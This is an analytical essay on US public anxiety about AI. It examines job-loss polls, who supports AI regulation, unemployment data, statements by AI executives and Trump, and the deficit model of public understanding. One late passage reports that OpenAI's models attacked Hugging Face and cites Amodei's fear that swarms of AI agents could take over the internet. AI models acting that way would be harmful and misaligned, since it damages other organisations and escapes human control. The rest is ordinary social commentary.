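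*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, 7 points more than a year earlier. Of graduates and non-graduates, one group was at 29% and the other at 25%, but it isn't clear which was which. *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), an account of the Gallup poll by the Malaysian news agency Bernama, gives graduates the higher figure. It also puts graduates ahead in 2017, by 15% to 10%, which contradicts Gallup's statement that workers without degrees used to worry more.

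Bernama appears to have swapped the 2017 figures for graduates and other workers. If four in ten workers had degrees, Bernama's order would give an overall figure of 12% (0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10), while the reverse order would give 13%, which matches Gallup's national total. The same check can't show which order is right for 2026, because both give 27%. The order matters little for that year, since chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points even in a survey of 1,000 workers, half of them graduates. Graduates and other workers now worry about equally, and both groups worry much more than they did in 2017.

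Fear for one's job is also different from a low opinion of AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that people with more education tend to be more optimistic about AI, though much of that research predates the newest models. Optimistic people may still fear for their jobs. A pharmacist, for example, could expect AI both to discover drugs and to replace pharmacists.

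### Exposure, cushion and expected gain

Much of the conflict between these surveys makes sense if worry about work depends on three things that income, education and occupation each measure badly. Exposure is how much of a person's job AI can do. Cushion is what would protect them if they lost the job, such as savings, a home they own, or a good chance of finding other work. Expected gain is how much they think AI will benefit them if they keep the job.

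Occupation is the best guide to how exposed a worker is to AI. Education is also a rough guide, because graduates are more likely to spend the day reading, writing and calculating. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview published by Truex, the journalist Jasmine Sun explained why software is unusually exposed. AI models can learn from vast amounts of public code, everything they need to know about a program is usually on the computer, and anyone can check whether the program runs. Sun thinks people in the AI industry overestimate how easily other jobs will follow, because many of them have only worked in software.

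Workers in jobs exposed to AI do seem more anxious. Gallup found that people who used AI frequently at work were more afraid that it would displace them, except where their employers managed the change well. This could mean that using AI frightens people, or that people in exposed jobs use it more and have more to fear. Mike Noble, whose firm ran the voter poll, said that people with less education worry more because they are less "plugged in". Gallup's result counts against that explanation, since frequent users are presumably the most plugged in.

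Income is a better guide to how well people could absorb a financial loss. Baldassare and colleagues found that 46% of Californians with incomes under $40,000 would find it very difficult or nearly impossible to pay an unexpected $1,000 bill, compared with 19% of all adults. Renters were more than twice as likely as homeowners to worry about housing costs every day or almost every day (40% against 17%). Part-time workers were less likely than full-time workers to say their jobs were at least fairly secure. For a low-income renter who works part-time, losing a few shifts a week could mean missing the rent. The California question asked about reduced hours as well as lost jobs, which probably helps explain why the gap by income was so large.

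Graduates may have more savings, but they are more pessimistic about finding another job. In a January 2026 Gallup poll, 27% of graduates and 44% of non-graduates said it was a good time to find a quality job, according to an Axios article reposted by prorevnews (2026). That was the widest gap since the series began in 2001. Savings could reduce graduates' worry while pessimism about jobs increases it, which may be one reason education predicts worry so poorly.

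People in better-paid occupations also expect to gain more from AI. Among employees who used AI, about 6 in 10 in managerial, healthcare and technology jobs said it had made them at least somewhat more productive, compared with 45% in service jobs (Carrier Management, 2026). But a more productive employee does not necessarily earn more. If a paralegal can now review twice as many contracts, the law firm may raise her pay, lower its prices, or let another paralegal go.

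### An engineer and a receptionist

A worker who is more likely to lose her job to AI may also be better able to cope with the loss. Suppose a software engineer earns $180,000, has a year's spending in savings, and is three times as likely to lose her job to AI as a part-time hotel receptionist. The receptionist earns $19,000, rents her flat and could live for two weeks without pay.

| | Engineer | Receptionist |
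|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the job within three years | 30% | 10% |
| Months of spending in savings | 12 | 0.5 |
| Months needed to find another job | 8 | 3 |
| Months without money if the job goes | 0 | 2.5 |
| Expected months without money | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row is the chance of losing the job multiplied by the months without money that would follow. It leaves out unemployment benefits, which would help both women, and cuts in hours, which would hurt the receptionist more. If a pollster asked how likely they were to lose their jobs, the engineer would be more pessimistic, but if the question was how concerned they were, the receptionist might well be more worried, because she could lose her home, while the engineer would have an unpleasant year.

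This result assumes that the engineer finds work in eight months. If AI can do her job, it can do the same job at every other company, and her search might take 20 months. Her money would then run out after 12 months, leaving her without any for 8, so her expected time without money would rise to 2.4 months (30% of 8), nearly ten times the receptionist's. Sun found a similar fear among young technology workers in San Francisco. Many had assumed that a six-figure salary at 22 was the start of a secure career, but now they talked of having only a short time to make enough money to be safe.

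The engineer may still be more enthusiastic about AI than the receptionist. AI makes the engineer faster, her employer may pay her partly in shares, and she can imagine starting a company with it. The receptionist mostly encounters AI as a check-in screen in the lobby.

These factors fit the surveys fairly well, but nobody has tested them together. A proper test would record each person's occupation, savings and chances of finding other work, and compare how well each predicts worry about AI. For now, the larger gap by income suggests that having a cushion matters a great deal, and the high figures for technology and finance suggest that exposure to AI does too.

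### Who wants AI regulated

Fear for one's job and support for AI regulation seem to relate to class in different ways. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States.

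Lundgren and Tallberg then used a regression to predict each person's answer from their age, gender, education, income, occupation and several attitudes. A coefficient of 0.2 for high education, for example, would mean that highly educated people scored on average 0.2 points higher on the seven-point scale than people with little education in the same country who matched them on the model's other variables. Support for regulation rose with age, education and income, but did not differ significantly by occupation.

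People with the highest incomes were, if anything, more supportive of regulation than those with the lowest. This counts against the view that the demand for rules comes mainly from people who fear for their wages. But the model also controls for how risky people think AI is, so the income coefficient compares rich and poor people who see the same amount of risk. If poorer people want regulation because they see AI as more dangerous, the coefficient leaves out that part of their support.

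Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the lack of a difference by occupation means fears about displacement are widely shared. The evidence for this is weak. They sorted everyone into four occupational categories, which can't separate exposed jobs from safe ones, and the survey question didn't mention work. They also list this analysis as exploratory, meaning they had not specified it before collecting the data. The samples came from opt-in online panels, and only 7% of the American respondents were in the lowest education group before weighting.

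A second part of the study asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because a computer combined these features at random, the researchers could measure each one's effect on people's choices. Aiming at safety instead of innovation made people 12 points more likely to choose a proposal.

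Well-paid, highly educated professionals and managers preferred safety, but less strongly than other people did, and they leaned more strongly towards having governments write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg call this group "elite", but it would include hospital managers and accountants as well as the executives and senior officials whom critics accuse of ignoring the public.

### Frey's argument

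In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that whether people welcome or fight a new technology depends on whether it makes workers more productive or replaces them. The telescope helped astronomers do more astronomy, for example, while the power loom did the weaver's job. Frey argues that people whose incomes depend on the old way of working have good reason to resist its replacement, even if society eventually becomes richer, because they may not live long enough to benefit.

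The Luddites are Frey's best-known example of resistance to machines. They were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Frey thinks they understood their own position well enough, although historians once accused them of failing to understand progress. Wages stagnated for decades while output grew, and the gains went mainly to the owners of the machines. For much of the twentieth century, workers who left farms or lost jobs to machines could often find better-paid work in factories and offices, and they put up much less resistance.

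Frey's argument therefore depends on whether workers have other options as well as on whether machines threaten their jobs. People can tolerate losing a job to a machine if they can find a better one. Paul Krugman has asked whether the public always reacts to innovation this way. In Frey's account it doesn't, because the reaction depends on whose income is at stake. If Frey is right, the manners of today's AI executives matter much less than how their products affect people's pay.

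In the January poll of lower-wage workers that Axios reported, 70% favoured halting work on any AI likely to wipe out large numbers of jobs. The threat to their incomes may explain this answer, but Axios reports no equivalent figure for better-paid workers, so the poll can't confirm it. In the same poll, 86% said they would take part in free training, which suggests that many would accept the technology if someone offered them a way to another job. Merit America, the non-profit whose co-chief executive commented on the results, works on that kind of training, so it has an interest in the finding.

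Fear of losing one's own job is too rare to account for the whole backlash. About six in ten American adults have a job, and 27% of workers worry about theirs becoming obsolete, which comes to about 16% of adults. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Even if that group included every worried worker, those workers would make up less than a third of it.

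Frey's argument looks stronger if people also think about the rest of their household. The 53% who told Ipsos they were concerned included anyone worried about a spouse's or adult child's job, and a retired couple may depend on a son who works in a call centre. But "concerned" can mean mild worry, and only 27% were very concerned.

### Who has lost work so far

If people resist technologies that replace their incomes, those whose incomes AI has already replaced should resist it most. So far there seem to be few of them, and they are not the people with the smallest financial reserves.

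California has built a tracker to look for job losses linked to AI. According to TechInformed, the California Policy Lab and the state's employment department sort unemployment claims by how exposed each claimant's former occupation was to AI. One measure estimates whether language models could at least halve the time tasks take. Another uses Anthropic's records of how often people use Claude for the tasks in each occupation.

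Up to May 2026, the tracker showed no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations, but claims from graduates in those occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high. Claims were also elevated in technology-heavy industries and in the Bay Area, where claims from highly exposed workers rose by more than 50%. The researchers attribute the first increase, in 2023, mainly to the job market settling down after the pandemic, but they find that this explains less well why claims from graduates stayed high.

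The tracker can detect layoffs that companies blame on AI. The researchers estimated that about 58% of the workers affected by such layoffs at six large employers claimed benefits within ten weeks. If AI had caused hundreds of layoffs on that scale across California, the statewide figures would presumably have shown it. But a high exposure score shows only that AI could do a claimant's former tasks or that someone has used it for them, not that AI caused the layoff. The tracker also misses freelancers, people who quickly find new jobs, and people who never had a job to lose.

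Graduates looking for work may be the most important group, because a company that stops recruiting them can shrink its staff for years without anyone filing for unemployment benefits. Stanford researchers who analysed data from the payroll company ADP found slower employment growth in some occupations exposed to AI, especially among younger workers, as TechInformed reports. They caution that this is only a correlation, and companies that hired too many people just after the pandemic would have slowed their hiring anyway. A June update from the Budget Lab at Yale found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

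The rise in claims from exposed graduates is more consistent with how graduates' fears have changed than with who is most afraid now. Graduates used to worry much less than other workers but have caught up, as Frey's argument would predict for people whose work a new technology has begun to threaten. But most of the increase in their worry between 2017 and 2023 came before there was much sign of AI taking their jobs, so they must have been reacting to what they expected. The poorest workers also remain more worried than the best paid, even though the clearest signs of trouble are in office work. They could least afford to lose their jobs, though they may be wrong about how soon AI will reach them.

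If companies replace workers mainly by not hiring them, many of the people who lose most will never know for certain that AI was responsible, and others may blame it for losses it didn't cause. Frey's weavers could see the machine that had replaced them and knew who owned it, but a 23-year-old who has sent out 200 applications without a reply can't tell whether the reason is AI, high interest rates or a weak CV.

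## What AI leaders and officials have said about public anxiety

The claim that elites dismiss popular anxiety about AI is true of only some powerful people. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers depend on, has called some common fears nonsense, and President Trump has called them a hoax. But Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the fear is justified, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted worse outcomes than many voters expect.

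A statement below counts as dismissing if the speaker treats public anxiety about AI as mistaken or dishonest. It counts as conceding if the speaker accepts that people are unhappy with AI, and sometimes that they have reason to be. It counts as alarming if the speaker predicts the harm that people fear.

| Date | Speaker | Position | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Alarming |
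| November 2025 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | It is amazing that AI leaves people unimpressed | Dismissing |
| January 2026 | Huang | "Doomers" have done a lot of damage | Dismissing |
| February 2026 | Suleyman | AI will automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months | Alarming |
| March 2026 | Altman | AI is unpopular, and the next few years will be painful | Conceding, alarming |
| April 2026 | Altman | Fear and anxiety about AI are justified | Conceding |
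| July 2026 | Huang | Predictions of extinction or huge job losses are nonsense | Dismissing |
| August 2026 | Amodei | The public's negative view reflects a crisis of trust | Conceding |
| August 2026 | Altman | People hate data centres, at least for now | Conceding |
| September 2026 | Amodei | AI development needs to slow down | Alarming |
| September 2026 | Trump | Warnings about AI are a hoax | Dismissing |

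Journalists pick out striking remarks, so the number of entries of each kind means little. Looking at who each speaker was answering is more useful.

### The targets of the dismissals

In November 2025, Suleyman posted that it "cracks me up when I hear people call AI underwhelming", according to Windows Central, which connects the post to a backlash against Microsoft's plans for AI in Windows. The Verge had just reported that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, mostly failed at tasks shown in its own advertisements. Harrison Dupré, in *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*, treats the post as a sign that AI executives don't understand why people dislike their products. That is fair, but the post was about disappointment with AI, and a customer who finds Copilot useless isn't necessarily anxious about AI.

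Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang mostly criticized other elites. On the podcast *No Priors* in January, he blamed "very well-respected people" for spreading a "doomer narrative", as Wccftech reported. He argued that pessimism frightens people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). In July he said it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He also suggested that some companies talk about safety to get regulations that favour them, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Nvidia also has an interest in the debate, since it sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down.

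Even if Huang was thinking of rival executives, he was also dismissing the third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction. He wasn't contradicting everyone who worries about jobs, though. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but few pollsters have asked whether they expect it to destroy half of them.

Trump's posts of September 14 followed an essay by Amodei calling for slower development and a message from Altman supporting the idea. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), the president was pushing back against technology leaders who wanted more government oversight, and he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Huang, who was recording a podcast, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) describes the president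 as making the safety debate personal.

But Trump also wrote of a conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers". Most opponents of data centres are ordinary residents, so this is the clearest case in the record of a powerful person dismissing the public. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that he also compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he has long rejected. Although he had treated the warnings as a hoax, two weeks later he met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News.

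### What Altman and Amodei conceded

In March, Altman acknowledged at an infrastructure conference run by the investment firm BlackRock that AI "is not very popular in the US right now." The interviewer had asked where the United States was most vulnerable in the global AI race, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. Altman described unpopularity as one of several obstacles that could slow the country's adoption of AI. In the same interview, though, he said that decisions about AI should not belong to a handful of companies.

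Altman went further in April, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified," he wrote in a blog post quoted in Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026). Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* welcomed his call for democratic control of AI but pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against California's SB 1047, a bill to set safety standards for the most advanced models.

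In August Altman told Time that people clearly hate data centres, "right now, at least". *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Sachin Katti, who oversees OpenAI's supply of computing power, told the magazine that the company should have bought "a lot more" of it. A company can accept that people dislike what it is doing and still do more of it. This is probably closer to what critics mean by indifference than any insult from Huang, and a record of statements alone will tend not to show it.

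According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*, the investor Gavin Baker argued that Amodei's warnings had helped turn the public against AI. Amodei replied that the real problem was "a crisis of trust", in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. He said ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of planning some new way to cheat them. He also said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

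Amodei traces this distrust back decades. That may be right for government and business in general, but Americans' doubts about technology companies look more recent. *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI* (Renbarger, 2026) cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans with a positive view of the computer industry fell from 75% in 2017 to 59% in late 2025. A majority still liked the industry, so distrust of AI can't simply be an old dislike of computer companies.

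Amodei's candour about the risks of AI has not made him popular. In a CNBC Generation Lab survey of Americans aged 18 to 34, more than three in four did not trust him to act responsibly with AI, while about 70% distrusted Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Amodei maintains that honesty about risks is no worse for public trust than ignoring them. The survey can't settle whether he is right, because nobody knows how much people would have trusted him if he had sounded more optimistic.

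### Leaders who predict the harm

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and that companies and government should stop "sugar-coating" this. That November, Suleyman was amazed that people were unimpressed by AI. In February 2026, he predicted that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers do at a computer, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*.

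Warnings of extinction go back further. Platformer quotes Altman saying in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics usually complain that these men keep building AI even though they acknowledge it is dangerous.

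Some leaders have since softened their predictions about jobs. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei now describes AI as multiplying what workers produce, that Altman has made a similar turn, and that both their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The two men may have changed their minds because of the evidence. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). But workers who heard the warning in 2025 and the reassurance in 2026 have little reason to rely on either.

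After OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Amodei wrote in a September essay that he feared a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. In an interview broadcast that weekend, he said "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

So the description in the indifference argument fits Trump and, with some qualification, Huang. It does not fit what Altman and Amodei say, though it may fit what their companies do. People who discount public fear also give reasons for doing so, and those reasons could be right even if the people are self-interested.

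### Ignorance and the deficit model

One reason people fear AI is that they don't understand it. They do get some things wrong. Platformer's later column, *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, says critics have often overstated how much water data centres use, yet Renbarger reports that 64% of the people who opposed data centres in Quinnipiac's poll gave water as a reason. AI experts are also more hopeful than the public. This suggests that better information would calm people down.

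Researchers who study public attitudes to science call this the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, so experts can overcome their opposition by explaining. The sociologist Brian Wynne made the best-known argument against it in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England.

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the Cumbrian hills. British officials first said there would be no lasting effect, then in June banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area for three weeks. They expected the caesium to bind to the soil, as it does in clay. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, where plants can still absorb caesium, so the sheep kept eating it. The ban became indefinite, and on some farms it lasted until 2012.

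The farmers knew a great deal about sheep, though little about caesium. Officials advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but the farmers needed that grass later in the year. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral would absorb the caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens, and the scientists eventually gave up the experiment for that reason. Many farmers also suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, as a source of the contamination. Officials blamed Chernobyl, but later attributed only about half of the caesium to it and the rest to older sources, including the fire and weapons tests.

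Wynne concluded that the farmers were judging the experts as well as the radiation. The experts had been confident and wrong, and they had not consulted the farmers. Teaching the farmers more about caesium would not have helped, because their distrust came from what they had seen the officials do.

Britain's dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops raised the same issue nationally. In 1996, after years of insisting that British beef was safe, ministers admitted that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. GM food reached British shops that year. Shoppers happily bought a cheap, clearly labelled GM tomato purée, but by 1999 public hostility had led supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

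In 2003 the British government sponsored a public debate, *GM Nation?*. More than half of the roughly 37,000 people who returned its questionnaire said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. These people had chosen to take part, so they were probably more hostile than average. The organisers therefore also recruited 77 people with no previous involvement, who met in small groups, spent two weeks studying the subject and then met again. They became more willing to accept that GM technology might help medicine and poorer countries, but their doubts about the crops grew stronger.

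Neither case shows that the public is usually right. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones. British shoppers had sound reasons to distrust officials' assurances about safety, but they still seem to have been wrong about GM food.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Cumbrian farmers had knowledge that the scientists lacked. Most people have no comparable knowledge of how AI models behave, but they do know their own work. A call-centre supervisor may know better than an AI researcher which calls a chatbot would handle badly. But that knowledge helps her judge AI at work much more than it helps her judge the risk of extinction.

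GM food was also easy to avoid. A shopper could pick up a different tin and lose almost nothing, and once enough shoppers did, the supermarkets gave way. An employee whose company has adopted AI usually can't refuse it, and someone who gives up chatbots loses a tool that many people find useful. Mass refusal is therefore less likely to end the dispute over AI.

The biggest difference is that British officials told farmers and shoppers the danger was small, while the heads of several leading AI developers tell the public it is very large. A sizeable minority of the experts in Pew's survey also thought major harm was likely. If a government taught Americans exactly what AI experts believe, some would become more hopeful about medicine and others would be frightened for the first time.

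Research hasn't found a consistent link between how much people know about science or technology and how favourably they view it. *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were slightly more favourable to it, though the relationship varied a good deal between technologies. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who understood AI less were more open to using it, apparently because it seemed magical to them. In TechEquity's California survey, people who knew more were less worried but more supportive of regulation.

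These results can all be true, because being willing to use AI, worrying about it and wanting rules for it are different attitudes. None of the results suggests that teaching people about AI would end the backlash.

Critics of AI sometimes conclude too readily that learning about AI turns people against it. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 70% of Americans now call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, six points more than in 2024, and that more Americans see it as harmful. But both national figures can rise even if the people who learned more are not the ones who became more worried. Gallup's measure of perceived harm also fell between 2023 and 2025, when Americans were presumably learning about AI.

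### Using AI and disapproving of it

Someone who doubts the polls might say that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than survey answers. On this view, people can complain about AI in a survey without giving anything up, but they would stop using it if they really thought it harmful.

An NBC News poll in March 2026 makes that hard to believe. Ojha, in *AI has a PR problem*, reports that 56% of registered voters had used an AI tool in the previous two or three months, and that 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Even if all the non-users (44% of voters) thought the risks were greater, the remaining 13% who thought so must have been users, which is nearly a quarter of all users. If the view were equally common among users and non-users, about 32% of voters would have both used AI and thought its risks were greater (0.56 × 0.57).

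People who use AI tend to like it more, but even the heavy users in Annenberg's survey were evenly split. The difference between users and non-users also overstates how much using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who already like AI use it more.

Social media is a clear example of a product that people use only because others do, even though they would rather not have it around. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. The average was about $59. But students were willing to pay an average of about $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, stop using it.

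AI at work could have the same effect. A freelance copywriter may use AI because her competitors do and clients now expect a draft by the afternoon, even though she wishes nobody had it. The TikTok result doesn't show how many AI users feel this way, but the same experiment with chatbots would. Until someone runs it, high use is weak evidence that people don't mean what they tell pollsters. Ojha, who is optimistic about AI, says the industry has wrongly assumed that a useful technology is also a legitimate one.

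### Whether new jobs will appear

History gives good reasons not to panic about work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in types of job that had not existed in 1940. Huang says warnings can themselves do harm. He told an interviewer in the spring that it would be "hurtful" if they persuaded students not to become software engineers and the country turned out to need more engineers (Fortune, 2026).

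The job market in mid-2026 gave his side some support. Platformer reported that unemployment was steady at 4.3%. It also reported that employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had shrunk by only 0.2% in a year, according to payroll data on 4.6 million workers from a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

The same data give young workers reason to worry, even if the national figures look healthy. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI was falling by 3.8% a year. At that rate, it would fall by about 18% in five years (1 − 0.962⁵). AI may not be the cause, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes much of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work.

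The historical argument also concerns the total number of jobs over decades, while most people worry about their own job over the next few years. Altman told the BlackRock conference that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer" and almost immediately added that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment", so someone with a mortgage could agree with him and still be terrified of losing their job.

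History is an even weaker guide if Suleyman is right. New jobs appeared in the past because people could do things that machines couldn't. If AI can do most tasks at a computer by August 2027, the end of his 18-month forecast, it will probably also be able to do many of the new computer-based tasks. This makes it difficult for technology leaders to reassure the public with history while impressing it with forecasts like Suleyman's.

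### Manufactured fear

Baker and Huang say that warnings from prominent people created much of the public's fear. Platformer, which is far more critical of the industry, partly agrees, arguing that the people building AI "co-created" the hostility by saying for years that the technology was imminent and dangerous.

The timing gives this some support, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement in May 2023, during the sharpest rise in public concern. But ChatGPT was also new then, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

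Amodei's warnings about jobs are a less likely cause, because most Americans already expected AI to reduce employment months before he forecast job losses, and that majority has grown only modestly since. His forecast is a more plausible cause of the later rise in perceived harm that Gallup and Quinnipiac measured, but much else happened that year, including layoffs that companies blamed on AI.

Experiments are better evidence than timing for whether warnings about AI caused the backlash. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read. Warnings from "doomers" therefore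 account for some of the fear of extinction, but probably not for most of the backlash.

Some grievances, such as higher prices, arise without anyone promoting them. According to Platformer, AI companies' demand for memory chips had helped push up the prices of some Apple computers and tablets by as much as 25%.

Baker's complaint would justify discounting public fear only if Amodei's warnings were false or exaggerated, which Baker would have to show separately. An accurate warning, such as a hurricane forecast, can also frighten people without the fear being manufactured.

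### Better messaging

Altman took a milder view on David Senra's podcast, saying that AI leaders had "not done a very good job" of explaining the technology's benefits, though he thought some public scepticism was healthy (Washington Examiner, *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’*). In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was built on fear and that OpenAI's positive message would win over time.

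Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, compares AI companies to airlines, which discovered that naming a fear about their own product was worse than saying nothing. Gioino argues that an airline that advertises how rarely it crashes makes passengers think about crashes, and an AI company that constantly talks about safety likewise makes people wonder what is unsafe.

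People give milder answers when asked about "programs like ChatGPT," which suggests that wording affects opinion about AI. But most Americans already expect AI to help medical research, and many are hostile to AI anyway, so telling them about this benefit again is unlikely to change much.

The comparison with airlines is also incomplete. Silence worked for them mainly because crashes became so rare that passengers stopped thinking about them, and regulators and investigators had a lot to do with that. Amodei makes a similar point when he says that most people would find an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" would work. His view is convenient for him, because it means his own warnings did little damage. But he also accepts that his company has yet to deliver, which he probably would have left out if he were only looking for an excuse.

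Investors want to hear that AI will do the work of expensive employees, but those employees can read the same interviews, which is a further difficulty that AI companies can't solve with better wording. Suleyman, for example, made his forecast about lawyers and accountants to the Financial Times, which many people in both professions read.

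## Whether feeling ignored turns people against AI

Most Americans feel they have little say over AI, and people who expect it to destroy jobs tend to think worse of their political system. Both facts are consistent with the second claim in the indifference argument, that dismissive elites drive the backlash. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether dismissing people's fears makes them more opposed to AI. The closest experiments suggest that just thinking about the threat can make people lose faith in those in charge.

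The claim assumes a process with four steps. First, an illustrator, for example, loses half her commissions after publishers begin using image generators. Second, she blames identifiable people, such as the executives whose companies trained their models on pictures like hers. Third, she tries to object but finds she has no say, because she knows nobody at an AI company and her senator replies with a form letter. Finally, she resists however she can, perhaps by signing a petition against a data centre in the next county.

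Dismissal matters at the third step. If dismissal drives the backlash, an illustrator whose complaint is taken seriously should end up less hostile than one whose complaint is sneered at, even though both have lost the same income.

### AI populism and its critics

Jasmine Sun describes much the same process in *AI populism's warning shots*. In her account, AI populists think "out-of-touch billionaires" are pushing AI onto an unwilling public in order to lay people off and monitor them, and they think so whether or not they find ChatGPT useful. Sun's friends in the industry complain that banning data centres merely sends construction abroad. She thinks they are probably right but have missed the point. "When people feel disempowered, they grasp at whatever leverage they can get," she writes, and most people know nobody who works on AI and have no way to influence it except through such bans.

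The technology writer Brian Merchant replied that most people are not forming a new worldview about AI. In a passage reprinted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, he argues that they see AI as "an extension of an already inequitable system", and that AI populism is just populism. Talking Points Memo similarly suggests that AI has become a focal point for resentment of a society in which a few very rich people make the big decisions. It also warns that a logical explanation can have little to do with what the public thinks.

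If Merchant is right, people who dislike AI should dislike other powerful industries too, and AI executives could do little to change their minds. Sun's account implies that AI populists would still oppose AI even if it helped them. Some people do seem that firm. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes two studies covering four uses of AI. Most participants did not object to AI, but most of those who did said they would still object even if it proved beneficial. These people need not be populists, since someone with no opinion about billionaires may still think a machine should never write a eulogy.

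Few Americans seem to hold the whole AI populist worldview. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll in which 14% of voters described AI as innovative or helpful, 14% called it a bad idea and 12% were cautious. The share who were afraid of AI or called it dangerous had fallen from 16% in 2023 to 10%. And 79% felt they controlled technology rather than the other way round, the same as nearly 30 years earlier.

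In another Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, which no AI populist would accept. That was more than chose state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%), but the three government options together drew 61%, so voters preferred public oversight by a wide margin. Americans also appear to judge data centres much as they judge other large industrial projects, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*.

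Individual parts of the worldview are much more popular. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that 63% of adults think AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations, not ordinary Americans. Someone can believe that and still welcome AI, just as someone can think drug companies make too much money and still take their medicine.

### How many people feel ignored

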